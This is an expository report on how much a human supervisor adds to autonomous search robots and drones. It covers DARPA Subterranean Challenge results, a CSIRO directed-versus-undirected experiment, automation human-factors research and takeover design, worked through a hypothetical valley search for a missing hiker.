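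## Does a human supervisor still improve the result?

Estimates of fan-out are based on the assumption that drones do better when a person attends to them. That was true when drones couldn't find their own way. If the valley drones can divide up the slope, steer between the trees and mark warm shapes by themselves, the operator may add little by redirecting them and could make the search worse by pulling a drone off a good route. To find out, researchers have to run the same search with and without a person's direction.

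### One supervisor for a whole team of robots

Some of the best evidence comes from the Subterranean Challenge, a three-year, $82 million DARPA contest in which robots searched tunnels, underground buildings and caves. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) describes the final, held in a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky, in September 2021. Eight teams with real robots each had an hour to find 40 objects, including mannequins that stood in for survivors, mobile phones, backpacks and gas-filled rooms. A report scored a point if it named the right kind of object and placed it within 5 metres of its true position. Each team could send only 45 reports, so it could not make many guesses.

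Underground, the robots had no GPS and often no radio link. They faced darkness, smoke, stairs, and obstacles that closed off a passage after a robot had gone through. Teams brought mixtures of walking, wheeled, tracked and flying robots. Four crew members could help prepare them, but only one person, the human supervisor, could manage them during the run, so a team couldn't make up for weak autonomy by giving each robot its own pilot. These conditions are close to those beyond the ridge in the valley, except that the supervisor learned at once from a scoring computer whether each report was right, while a rescuer has to wait until somebody has walked to the spot.

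The scores can't show how much the supervisors contributed, because every team had one.

### Twelve missions with and without direction

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) made that comparison in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, using the robots of CSIRO Data61, an Australian team that tied for the highest score in the final and came second on a tie-break. Seven of the nine researchers work at CSIRO, so they were testing their own organisation's system. The researchers began with the logs of four hour-long cave runs, in which operators had steered robots by hand for less than nine minutes in total, suggesting that the robots might manage alone.

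The controlled experiment had 12 half-hour missions over three days at CSIRO's test site in Brisbane. The team changed the course each day and placed 16 objects in it. Two expert operators each ran two missions a day, directing the robots in the first and leaving them to explore by themselves in the second. Most missions used two tracked robots and one four-legged robot, and one pair of missions added a second legged robot.

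In the directed missions, the operator could do anything from marking a priority area to driving a robot with a joystick. He mostly used directed autonomy. In this mode, software generated tasks, such as exploring an unvisited branch, and the robots bid for them so that the best-placed robot took each one. The operator could add tasks or raise a region's priority without having to plan the route. In the undirected missions, he could not intervene once the robots began exploring, even if he saw one getting stuck. In both kinds of mission, safety observers followed the robots and stopped any that were about to cause damage.

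With human direction, the robots found 90 of 96 objects, compared with 81 without it, an increase of 11.1 per cent. They also covered 17,714 square metres, up 11.2 per cent from 15,937, and travelled 9,455 metres, up 13.6 per cent from 8,324. Robinson and colleagues give slightly lower percentages because they divide each difference by the average of the two totals.

The figure of 81 also seems too high. The paper's mission-by-mission results list 79 objects found in time, plus two that the operator confirmed just after mission 8 ended. According to the text, those two did not score, but the total appears to include them.

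| Missions | Course | Found with direction | Found without direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 2 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 2 | 14 | 14 (and 2 too late) |
| 9 and 10 | 3 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 3 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | | 90 | 79 |

Missions 5 and 6 account for seven of the 11 extra objects. Without that pair, the totals are 76 and 72.

During the directed missions, the robots spent 70 per cent of the time in directed autonomy and 12 per cent exploring with no input from the operators. The operators steered by hand very little by any of the reported figures, but those figures are inconsistent. Robinson and colleagues report an average of 2 minutes 3 seconds per mission and call it 7.6 per cent of mission time, although it is 6.8 per cent of 30 minutes. Elsewhere they give 1.25 per cent. The lower figure may be a share of the robots' combined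 time, but with three robots that would be about 2.3 per cent.

Robots made their first find sooner when an operator directed them, after an average of 2 minutes 24 seconds instead of 3 minutes 2 seconds. But operators who directed robots took longer to handle detections, averaging 1 minute 43 seconds to look at one and another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it. In undirected missions, operators took 1 minute 8 seconds to look and 31 seconds to submit. The rules may explain part of the difference, because operators in directed missions could correct an object's label or position before submitting it, while those in undirected missions could only confirm detections that were already correct.

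The longest wait between a detection and its review came in mission 1. A robot detected the mannequin after 43 seconds, but the operator didn't look at the picture until almost 11 minutes into the mission, and reported it nearly three minutes after that. In mission 2, the undirected robots took more than four minutes to detect the mannequin, yet the operator reported it six minutes earlier than in mission 1. This pair wasn't typical, because in the three other pairs with both times on record, the report came an average of 40 seconds earlier when the robots were directed. The operators also had no instructions to report quickly. In the valley, a drone that reaches the hiker sooner helps only if the ground team also hears of the find sooner.

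On the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, the operators rated mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher when directing, but they didn't rate their own performance significantly better. One operator said that watching without being able to help was less stressful but more frustrating.

The directed missions had two safety events and the undirected missions had three. In the directed missions, an observer stopped a robot on a steep ramp, and another robot fell into a ditch. In the undirected missions, one robot got caught on equipment, one fell over and one pulled on temporary fencing. Robinson and colleagues report this as 34 per cent fewer stops for the same amount of robot time, but one more event in the directed missions would have made the counts equal.

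### How far to trust the difference

The directed mission always came first in each pair, so the order could have affected the results. By the second mission, the operator had seen the course and knew what many of the objects looked like in place, which would help him confirm detections quickly. But the robots had already done one mission and might have been more likely to break down. The experiment can't separate these effects from the effect of the operator's direction, though alternating the order would have helped.

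The robots' detectors raised so many false alarms that an operator had to confirm each find, even when nobody was directing the robots. The comparison therefore measures how much direction adds when someone is already checking the pictures. The robots would presumably have done worse without that check, but nobody tested this.

Some of the gain may have come from the operator interpreting data rather than directing robots. In mission 1 he had to locate an object by searching the map around an imprecise detection, and he doubted that the robots could have scored that point without him. In a video frame from mission 4, he noticed an object that the software had missed, but the rules did not let him report it.

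The sample is also small. Human direction did better in three of the six pairs and tied in the other three. If direction made no difference and each unequal pair was equally likely to go either way, there would still be a one-in-eight chance of it winning all three. Both operators had taken part in about 100 earlier runs with the system, leading half of them, so the results are weak evidence of how a volunteer with two days' training would do.

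All the robots in the 12 missions travelled on the ground, mostly outdoors, and the team had set up radio relays around the course in advance. The experiment is therefore evidence about what a supervisor adds with a reasonable radio link, which she wouldn't have behind the ridge.

### Where direction helped

In missions 5 and 6, a newly added obstacle left only a narrow gap. The operator got the robots through it in mission 5, but the undirected robots in mission 6 failed to search much of the course beyond it. He believed they had needed very little help. One had squeezed through the gap and then stopped because the software gave it no new task. He thought driving it a short way past a chair, or setting a couple of waypoints, would have been enough.

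The obstacle did not always stop the undirected robots. In mission 8, on the same course, they found 14 objects, twice as many as in mission 6. Across all six missions, they found between 7 and 16 objects, while the directed robots always found at least 14. A supervisor may therefore help mainly by preventing very bad runs, which matters a great deal to a rescue service that searches a valley only once. One bad run is weak evidence for this, but the explanation fits what the operators said about when they were needed.

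Operators also helped by setting priorities. In mission 10, the undirected robots kept exploring small corners and large open spaces while part of a tunnel remained unsearched. The operator could see the unsearched part on the map and would have sent a tracked robot there. Operators preferred the legged robots for the tunnel, which had many side branches. Operators could also skip low-value areas when time was running out. In the valley, the operator might similarly send a drone to the lower gully while the drone still has a long list of easier places to check.

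In routine conditions, human direction made little difference. The directed and undirected robots covered about the same area in all four missions on the third course. In missions 11 and 12, the robots found all 16 objects with or without direction, and they finished about four minutes sooner without it. The operator said the undirected robots had done exactly what he would have done.

Intervention can also do harm. One operator recalled an earlier cave run in which he and his colleagues took over from software they didn't trust, rolled the robots over and damaged them. Another said a bad mood had made him want to intervene more often. After watching the undirected missions, the operators said they would intervene less in future.

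### The supervisor as a bottleneck

The supervisor of CERBERUS, the team that won the final, had too much to do. Tranzatto and colleagues attribute much of the overload to a gas detector set to respond at half the official concentration. Between the 10th and 15th minutes, one robot sent him 30 gas reports. He had to work through them while controlling the other robots, and the team scored no points between the 15th and 33rd minutes. Each time he switched robots, he also had to wait for the new robot's map and sensor data, which could take several seconds over the shared radio link.

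Some jobs went undone as a result. The robots had eight radio relays to drop along the way, but the team used only three, partly because the supervisor couldn't give much thought to where to place them. In the last seven minutes he set no new exploration goals, because he was deciding which of the finds already on his screen to report.

Other finalists had similar experiences. *NeBula* (2021), which describes team CoSTAR's system, reports that a single supervisor became a bottleneck even when the robots were near the entrance and had a working link. The team built assistant software to avoid overwhelming that person, as *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022) explains. On Team Explorer, only one person commanded the robots, but human aides reminded that person of tasks, according to *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (Sriganesh, Maier and colleagues, 2024).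 The same paper also quotes an analysis of the final, led by DARPA's Timothy Chung, which called the human teammate "often the critical performance limiter".

A supervisor can limit a team's performance and still improve it. Sorting through 30 reports of the same gas added almost nothing to the search, and a better threshold would have avoided most of the work. But two of the winning team's robots needed the supervisor's help when moving obstacles trapped them as they retraced their steps. One was in radio range, so he cancelled the manoeuvre and sent it to explore elsewhere. The other was out of range, and he didn't realise it was stuck. Only he could cancel the manoeuvre, so the robot stayed behind the obstacle for the rest of the run.

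This comparison was accidental and the two robots were in different places, but it shows a decision that was worth making and that nobody could make for the second robot. A simple rule for abandoning a blocked route might have freed both robots and given the supervisor more time for decisions that are harder to write into a rule.

### Few interventions, large effects

Team MARBLE, which finished third, tried to keep its supervisor's involvement low. In *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (Ohradzansky, Rush and colleagues, 2021), team members write that they emphasized autonomy in the earlier rounds, unlike rivals who relied heavily on the supervisor. By the final, the team had found situations where direct control improved the result. It also limited the fleet to four robots so that one person could keep track of them.

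According to *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023), the supervisor took manual control five times during the hour-long final, apart from launching the robots. He spent four minutes driving one robot through a narrow cave corridor and ten minutes guiding another through fog. The robots then found objects worth eight of the team's 18 points. The paper's text attributes six of those points to the help in the fog and two to the help in the corridor, but its table reverses the figures.

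The other three interventions earned no points. Two were brief precautions to keep robots from leaving the course. The third was an attempt to walk a robot down stairs, which took more than three minutes and failed because the radio link kept dropping out.

The two successful interventions probably added fewer than eight of the 18 points. Nobody ran the same mission without them, and the robots might have found other objects if the supervisor had left them alone. Besides steering the robots, he spotted five objects in their video that the detection software had missed, and some of these may be among the eight. The team hadn't originally planned to send him video and added it with a simple change of settings.

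The supervisor could do less about errors in position. Of the team's 34 reports, 11 failed because the object was more than 5 metres from the reported location. Ten of these were for phones or cubes that gave off a Bluetooth signal. A person can often recognise a backpack in a picture, but that doesn't correct the robot's position estimate.

The supervisor intervened only five times in an hour, but these interventions took 18 minutes altogether, or 30 per cent of the mission. He could spend ten minutes guiding one robot through the fog only because the other three didn't need him.

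### How often to intervene

Robinson and colleagues' results support the view that supervisors should intervene as little as possible in routine conditions, where directing the robots created more work and brought little or no gain. An operator who takes over one robot also neglects the rest. After watching an undirected mission, one operator in the study advised leaving the robots alone "unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene".

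The other view is that the supervisor is valuable because of those few occasions. Two interventions preceded eight of MARBLE's points, and one pair of missions accounts for most of the gain that Robinson and colleagues measured. Directing the robots only in mission 5 would have raised the total from 79 to 86, compared with 90 for directing them in all six, but nobody knew beforehand which mission would go wrong.

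In these views, a supervisor should leave a robot alone when it is doing well, but they differ over what to do with the time this frees. A manager who sees that the operator rarely touches the controls might give her 20 more drones or a second job. She may then be too busy to notice the one drone that needs her help, and this could go undetected in the average result for many missions. But if she has nothing else to do, she may stop paying attention.

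Robots could help by reporting their own difficulties. One operator in the Brisbane missions said he couldn't know about a motor fault until he next checked that robot and saw that it hadn't moved. He wanted alerts so that he could check it sooner. If a drone alerted its operator after a minute without progress, she could intervene rarely without watching it constantly. But she would still have to notice when a drone was efficiently searching the wrong place, because its software would have no fault to report.

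### Better software, and aircraft

These results come from software of 2021 and 2022, so they are a poor guide to how much a supervisor adds to current systems. The operators in Brisbane said that their robots' autonomy had improved significantly in the previous six to 12 months. Better software could remove several of the reasons operators intervened in these missions, for example by helping robots get through narrow gaps, detect that they have stopped receiving tasks or send fewer false alarms.

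Direction based on information that the robots don't have is harder to replace. The hiker's sister might call the trailhead to say that he always stops at a particular waterfall, or a helicopter crew might ask for part of the valley to be kept clear. The operator may need only one instruction to pass this on, so her contribution could remain valuable even as she spends less and less time directing drones. A fair test would have to include such news during the search. The Brisbane missions had a fixed set of objects and no outside information, so they may have understated what a person can add.

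The contest also provides little evidence about aircraft. In the earlier rounds, team CERBERUS had flown drones that operated without human supervision after take-off (Tranzatto, Mascarich and colleagues, 2022, *CERBERUS*). In the final, the team launched a drone with 18 minutes left, but it flew up into the top of the staging area because the team had no way to mark that space as off limits in three dimensions. A safety pilot landed it. Walking robots found all 23 objects that earned the team points.

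A supervisor may have less time to help a drone than to help a ground robot. A tracked robot that gets stuck can wait with its motors off, while a hovering drone keeps using its battery. Ten minutes of guidance through fog would use 40 per cent of a 25-minute flight. Steering by video also needs a good link, as the failed attempt on the stairs showed. The valley operator could help Drone 2 if it got stuck under the trees, but couldn't help Drone 4 in the gully. Before it leaves, Drone 4 needs a rule for when to give up on a blocked route, and enough spare battery to try another way out.

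## How do supervisors lose track of what a drone is doing, and how do they recover?

The operators in Brisbane advised leaving robots alone unless there was a clear reason to step in. A supervisor who follows that advice spends most of a search watching drones that are doing well. When one has a problem, she has to work out quickly what it is doing, but by then she may be out of the loop, meaning she has lost track of events. People fall out of the loop in several ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

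### How attention and skill fail

Attention fades when little happens. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) drew on laboratory studies to argue that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. In October 2009, the pilots of Northwest Airlines Flight 188 flew more than 100 miles past Minneapolis on autopilot, out of radio contact for over an hour, while they talked and used their laptops. They noticed that they had overshot when a flight attendant asked about the arrival time. The laptops distracted them, but people are more easily distracted when the aircraft requires no input.

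A complacent operator may be alert and busy, but she has stopped checking one system because it has always been right, and she spends the time on something else. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can make this worse by correcting for a fault, which hides it until it is beyond control. In February 1985, one engine of a China Airlines 747 lost power at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the wings nearly level by turning the controls further and further against the uneven thrust, while the captain focused on the falling airspeed. When he switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it. Similarly, a drone can tilt further and further into a strengthening wind while its icon stays where it should be.

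Automation bias means accepting a wrong suggestion from software, or missing a problem because the software didn't flag it. The Patriot crews in Iraq who failed to veto the computer's wrong engagements may be an example, although bias wasn't their only problem. In the valley, software might label a warm shape as a deer, and the operator might then see a deer in the blurred picture. Another alarm won't help her, because her mistake comes from believing the system.

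In a mode error, a person gives a command that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. The survey pilot at Wallsend kept pressing the return button after his drone had dropped into a mode that disabled the button, although the sticks still worked. Supervising several drones adds to the danger because they can be in different modes at once. Pushing a stick forward may set the speed of Drone 1 but the tilt of Drone 2, which has lost its position. Drone 2 would keep accelerating while the supervisor held the stick.

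Manual skill also decays. Bainbridge describes how an experienced plant operator changes a setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After months of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. Air France Flight 447 is the best-known aviation case. In June 2009, ice blocked its speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people aboard died. The two co-pilots had never trained to fly manually at high altitude, so they may never have learned some of the skill they needed.

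### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge argues that designers regard people as unreliable and so automate as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer couldn't automate, plus the job of monitoring the machine. But the machine is used because it makes decisions faster and takes more factors into account than she can, so she can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

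Taking over is harder still, because it happens when something has gone wrong. The operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than usual, but automation has given her less practice. She also knows less about what is happening than if she had been controlling the process herself. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A volunteer who relieves the valley operator in the middle of a search also needs time to catch up, but the drone's 25-minute battery leaves little.

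Endsley describes the problem more generally in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) and calls it the automation conundrum. The more autonomy engineers add to a system, and the more reliable it becomes, the less its operators know about what it is doing and the less likely they are to be able to take over. An operator whose drones fail only once a year has good reason to look elsewhere, and she gets too little practice at rescuing them to remember what to do.

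Her *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) adds that people have trouble understanding AI and recognizing its limits. An operator in 1983 could at least study the rules a controller followed. The language model in Cleland-Huang and colleagues' search system gave opposite answers about the same bicycle, so its operator has no stable rule to learn.

### Does more automation really make failures worse?

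Bainbridge and Endsley agree that automation improves routine performance but makes recovery worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their earlier analysis of 18 experiments, which supported the effect. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while the software functioned, but when it failed, they performed worse and were less aware of the situation.

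The degree of automation had a correlation of 0.51 with routine performance, −0.34 with performance after a failure and −0.29 with situation awareness, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no consistent relationship. The drawbacks were therefore less consistent than the benefit. They seemed most likely when software went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions, as when a drone decides to investigate a warm shape instead of only marking it.

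Jamieson and Skraaning found no such trade-off in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). They tested licensed nuclear operators in a full power plant simulator with realistic procedures. The operators' situation awareness rose with more automation, and they handled failures no worse. This is important evidence because most of the other experiments didn't use professionals doing their own complex work.

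Wickens and colleagues objected that the automation in that experiment never failed. A valve in the plant failed, but the software guiding the crews through their procedures kept working. The awareness questions were about which readings were important, rather than their values at that moment. Each condition had eight crews, perhaps too few to detect a difference, and the crews' own ratings of being out of the loop did follow the lumberjack pattern. But Wickens and colleagues concede that the question remains open for complex real work and that one of their own 18 experiments, on routing drones, conflicts with the effect.

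The distinction between a failed valve and failed software also applies to the drones in the valley. If Drone 2 finds a fallen tree across its route and suggests a detour, its software is helping the operator with a problem outside the drone, and more automation may well help her handle it better. If Drone 2's position estimate is wrong by 40 metres, the software is the problem, and its suggestions will be wrong too. The evidence that more automation makes the operator perform worse is stronger in this second case.

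One possible remedy is to leave the operator a real part of the work. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human machine system performance* (2014), the computer found and identified targets, and in one version the pilot kept the final decision to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they kept that decision than under full automation. Both forms of automation reduced tracking error compared with manual control. This supports giving the valley operator decisions that keep her looking at the pictures, though we can't tell from one weapons task how many she needs.

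Another approach is adaptive automation, which moves tasks between the person and the machine as conditions change. Johnson (2025) pooled studies from industrial settings in *Teaming With Technology* and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. A lower workload helps when three drones need attention at once, but an idle supervisor may need more work, such as judging some thermal images that the software could have handled alone.

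Giving people extra work just to keep them alert can backfire. Bainbridge warns that plant operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also cites an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because people still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too.

### Taking over Drone 2

Suppose the operator is studying a thermal image from Drone 1 when Drone 2, under the trees, gets a map match 40 metres from its odometry estimate. Either the odometry has drifted or the software has matched the wrong row of trees. The table divides the takeover into steps with invented times. Real times would vary with the person and the display.

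| Step | What the operator has to do | How it can go wrong | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Notice the warning and stop looking at Drone 1 | She takes it for another false alarm | 5 s |
| Finding the drone | Select Drone 2 | She selects the drone she was already thinking about | 5 s |
| Rebuilding the picture | Learn where it may be, what it has just done and which mode it is in | She reads the icon as its true position | 30 s |
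| Choosing | Compare the available actions | She accepts the first suggestion | 15 s |
| Acting | Send one command and check that the drone received it | She gives a command meant for another mode | 5 s |
| Returning control | Confirm that the drone has resumed the right plan | She leaves before it has | 20 s |

A minute passes before her command has any effect. At 10 metres per second, the drone would fly 600 metres in that time, perhaps much of it outside its boundary. If the drone stops and holds its position before it raises the alarm, that minute uses 4 per cent of a 25-minute battery.

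The alarm should name the drone and the problem so that the operator doesn't have to search for either. She can read "Drone 2 holding, position uncertain" in a second or two. If one red light covers the whole fleet, she has to check four icons first. Bainbridge similarly notes that operators of large plants need alarms to get to the right part quickly, but that too many flashing lights confuse them.

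Rebuilding an understanding of what the drone is doing takes the longest. According to Bainbridge, a person who controls a process remembers predictions and decisions that she expects to need later, not raw readings. A page of current telemetry won't restore those. The operator needs to know, for example, that Drone 2 crossed the stream two minutes ago, that its last good position fix was four minutes ago, and that she had given it permission to descend until 14:20. The ground station can help by showing the drone's track over the last few minutes along with her last instruction.

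She can now accept the map match, let the drone hold while she checks its video, send it above the trees for a satellite fix, or bring it home. The video shows a sharp bend in the stream with a boulder beside it, which she recognises on the satellite photograph, confirming that the map match was right. She marks the bend on the map, the drone corrects its estimate, and its planner takes it back inside the search area.

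Returning control to a drone requires as much care as taking it. Butler and colleagues warn that moving between levels of autonomy creates dangerous moments when neither the person nor the software has all the information. This is expert opinion rather than an experimental result, but this scenario illustrates the danger. The operator thinks Drone 2 has resumed its search, but it is still waiting for her to confirm the new position. She should wait until its status shows the new plan and it has started to move as expected. Then she has to catch up on the other three drones, which she hasn't looked at for over a minute.

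### Why taking the sticks can be the worst choice

If the operator in that example had flown Drone 2 by hand, she might have tried to steer its icon away from the power line drawn on her map. Because the icon was 40 metres from the drone's true position, she could have flown the drone into the line. The video would have helped her avoid branches, but a thin cable is hard to see, and people can rarely tell which way is east in unfamiliar forest.

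Late video is another problem. Schleich and colleagues measured a round trip of 839 milliseconds on consumer drones. With a human reaction time of 0.25 seconds, about 1.1 seconds pass between a branch coming into view and the drone starting to respond. Even at a careful 3 metres per second, the drone gets 3.3 metres closer before it starts to brake. An out-of-practice pilot does even worse, because she pushes the stick, sees nothing happen, pushes harder, and then has to correct for both movements.

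Taking manual control may also leave the faulty part in use. In the common mode where the stick sets velocity, the drone still relies on its own velocity estimate. If that estimate has diverged, the drone will carry out the supervisor's commands incorrectly. A simpler mode doesn't use the estimate, but then she has to counter the wind herself with a one-second delay, while the other three drones go unattended.

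A crash in North Dakota shows that staying connected to a drone can be a mistake when the pilot's workstation fails. On 6 August 2021, an RQ-4B Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, had been in the air for 14 hours when the pilot's workstation on the ground locked up. Marchbank recounts the findings of the US Air Force investigation in *The unseen hand*. The drone had a programmed return for such a failure, but the pilot did not cut the link. As a result, it arrived too high, attempted to go around for another approach, and crashed north of the base. The investigators concluded that if the pilot had cut the link, the drone would have descended normally towards the runway. The pilot needed to know that the automation would work properly only with the link cut, even though staying connected was the more intuitive choice.

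A safe holding state gives the operator time to work out what the drone is doing. Bainbridge notes that some processes can simply be shut down, while others, such as an aircraft in flight, must first be stabilised. She suggests using heavily practised manual responses to allow time to think. A drone can often provide that time automatically by hovering, which doesn't require map coordinates if the drone can measure its distance and movement relative to nearby trees. It may hold its position relative to a tree to within half a metre even when its map position is 40 metres wrong.

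This is why a drone has to hold its position using something other than the estimate that has failed. If its camera-based odometry has diverged, it could use lidar or radar. Without another sensor, it may drift as the drone at Wallsend did, and a slow climb or an immediate landing might be safer. Holding also uses battery, so the rule for Drone 2 might be to hold for three minutes and then climb to get a satellite fix.

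Manual flying is still sometimes useful. If Drone 1 is crossing the open meadow and heading for a tree, and the video is sharp with almost no delay, the operator should stop it and can then steer it around the tree by hand. MARBLE's supervisor also appears to have gained points by steering robots himself, but those robots could stand still while he thought. For a drone under trees, stopping it and then giving it a new destination will usually be safer than flying it there by hand.

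### What the drone should explain

The operator could rebuild her picture faster if the drone's software showed her the right information. Engineers call this transparency. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory divided it into three levels, modelled on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. For Drone 2, they might look like this:

| Level | What it covers | Example |
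|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the machine is doing | Holding at 15 metres; two position estimates differ by 40 metres |
| 2 | Why | One of the estimates puts the drone outside its boundary |
| 3 | What it expects, and how sure it is | It can hold for three minutes; a climb should give a fix within 5 metres if nobody is jamming |

With only the first level, the operator would see that Drone 2 has stopped, but she might assume that a branch is in the way and order the drone forward. The second level would prevent that mistake, and with the third she would know how long she can take to respond. Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* lists similar items among the things people and machines need to share, such as each one's current ability to do its tasks and the actions it expects to take.

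Chen's group tested the idea in 2016 with 30 people who had to choose between plans that software proposed for a group of unmanned vehicles. They chose better with more levels of transparency, and their workload and response times did not increase. In a later convoy simulation from the same laboratory, showing people the reasons for a suggested route made them less complacent, but adding details whose meaning was ambiguous made them complacent again and worsened their decisions.

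The benefit may also depend on what the software does. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that transparency helped people supervise automation of individual components. A third experiment, in which the automation carried out whole procedures, did not reproduce this result. They advise caution about extending the principle to software that acts as an agent. A search drone that chooses its own tasks is closer to an agent than to an automated component such as a valve.

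Transparency also helps less when the position estimate is wrong, because an overconfident estimator will produce a clear, detailed explanation that is wrong too. If Drone 2 wrongly reports that it is within a metre of the planned route, adding reasons and a forecast may only make the operator trust the error more. She needs at least one piece of information that doesn't come from the estimator, such as the live picture or the time since the last position fix. She also needs to be able to read it all in seconds, because a paragraph from each of four drones would cause new delays.

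### Trust and awareness on real flights

Most of this evidence comes from simulators, where there is no risk of a real crash. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) covers about 200 hours of flight tests between 2021 and 2023 with a small aeroplane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. A safety pilot could ride along, or someone could supervise from the ground. Two test pilots and three engineers reviewed recordings of the flights and rated how much they had trusted the aircraft, from 0 to 1, and how much trust the situation had required.

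In the model that Wang and colleagues used, people intervene when a situation requires more trust in the automation than they have. During take-off and landing, the required trust rose and the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengaged the autopilot. In cruise, the aircraft held its path more precisely than the pilot could, trust slowly grew, and the hand moved away. This growing trust is reasonable, but it could also lead to complacency, and we can't tell from the recordings whether it made the pilots check less carefully.

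Some interventions had little to do with safety. Pilots sometimes took over while taxiing because the software drove too gently for them. In tests designed to shake the aircraft, they accepted larger movements when they were flying than when the software was, even though they knew the software had finer control. An operator's decision to take over is therefore weak evidence that a drone needed help.

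The trust ratings have serious limits. The crew gave them after the flights, partly by interpreting their own body language on video, and the flights were not designed to study trust. Five of the seven researchers work for Ribbit, the company that developed the autonomy. The paper's sample curves are for normal flights, so they help show how test crews remember their trust but provide very little evidence of how crews would respond to a surprise.

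*Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025) compared ordinary delivery flights in upstate New York. Two certified pilots made 16 flights within sight of the drone and three with it out of sight, when it had more autonomy. Observers rated situation awareness "highly effective" on all three of these flights, slightly better than on the others, but average ratings for keeping the drone on track were about 5 per cent lower. The researchers had expected more autonomy to improve both, and concluded that the results supported neither expectation.

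They call the work preliminary. With so few flights, the study had only a 19 to 61 per cent chance of detecting a real difference in the operators' performance, depending on the measure. The observers assessed awareness by how well a pilot monitored the drone's altitude, which doesn't test whether the pilot could predict what the drone would do next. The weather was mild, and the flights lasted between 2 and 23 minutes. All were shorter than the half hour in Bainbridge's claim about vigilance, so the good ratings don't count against it. Neither flight study timed a takeover after an unexpected failure.

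### Will better autonomy make takeover unnecessary?

If people are so bad at taking over, one could argue that engineers should improve the drones until nobody has to. Simple arithmetic strongly supports this argument. Suppose a drone fails on one flight in ten, and its well-practised operator rescues it nine times out of ten. That leaves ten lost drones per 1,000 flights. If a better drone fails once in 1,000 flights and its out-of-practice operator rescues only three in ten, 0.7 drones are lost per 1,000 flights. The second system is about 14 times safer, even though its operator is much worse at rescues.

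So the conundrum is no reason to keep drones unreliable, but it does mean that an organisation can't count on the operator as a backup just because she is present. In this example, 70 per cent of the remaining failures end in a loss, up from 10 per cent. If the organisation gives her ten times as many drones because they rarely fail, she will face ten times as many of those failures, with less time for each.

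The remaining failures are also likely to be the hardest. Engineers can write a rule for a low battery or a blocked gully once they have seen it often enough. They have more trouble with a drone that reports the wrong position with high confidence, because none of its own checks may show a problem. A spoofer might shift the drone's position estimate slowly enough to pass every plausibility test. The operator might notice that the stream is on the wrong side of the picture, but only if she is looking at it.

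Jamming can also hit all the drones at once, after the operator has got used to handling one problem a day. Alan Hobbs, a human factors researcher at San Jose State University and NASA, told Marchbank that a sudden emergency during a monotonous flight can startle a remote pilot. He suggested that comfortable chairs and subdued lighting may be the wrong design for a control station. A better layout might keep the operator awake, but it won't let her work out what four drones are doing at the same time. The drones would have to hold, and the software would have to rank them by how soon each will run out of battery or room.

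She can't take over Drone 4 while it is behind the ridge, so only better autonomy and the rules she gave it before it left can help it there. Treating every drone as if it were out of reach is the right approach for fast failures. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that when a failure leaves only seconds to respond, the automatic response has to be reliable, however much it costs. If the drone can hold for several minutes, though, a person still has time to contribute information its software lacks.

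To do that, she needs practice at events that hardly ever happen. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training operators. Making real drones fail more often would only teach the operator to distrust them, so she has to practise in a simulator. One exercise could put a drone 40 metres from its icon without any alarm and measure how long she takes to notice. Another could jam all four drones at once. The instructor should vary both exercises, because nobody can rehearse every fault, and an operator who has memorised two emergencies may treat a third as one of them.

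## Which interfaces let a person command instead of steer?

An operator who has practised for emergencies still needs a way to tell her drones what she wants and see how they have interpreted it. Control sticks are little use for this because they only control how one aircraft moves at that moment.

Suppose the valley operator learns that the hiker meant to follow the north side of the stream. She wants to tell the drones to search the north bank first but stay away from the power line. A volunteer on the ground team would know roughly what she means, but software needs more exact instructions. "First" could mean that the drones must finish the north bank before going anywhere else, or only that they should start there. "Away" doesn't specify a distance, and that distance must also allow for each drone's position error. If the line crosses the north bank, the two parts of the order conflict,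 and the drones will have to leave some ground unsearched.

Interfaces differ in how many of these gaps the operator must fill and how easily she can spot one the software filled wrongly.

| Interface | What the operator expresses | What the software fills in | What it shows back | How an error appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | Points along the north bank, clear of the line | The flight between points | The route on a map | A misplaced point, visible before take-off |
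| Plays | "Search bank", with the bank and a minimum distance | Which drones go, and their strips | The settings and progress | A default setting she never looked at |
| Priorities | A high value for the north bank, a closed area around the line | The order of areas, and who takes each | Coloured areas and assignments | Drones start on the south bank because it is nearer |
| Sand table | Any of the above, placed on a 3D model | The same | Heights, routes and drones in one scene | A line missing from the model, or a drone lost in the clutter |
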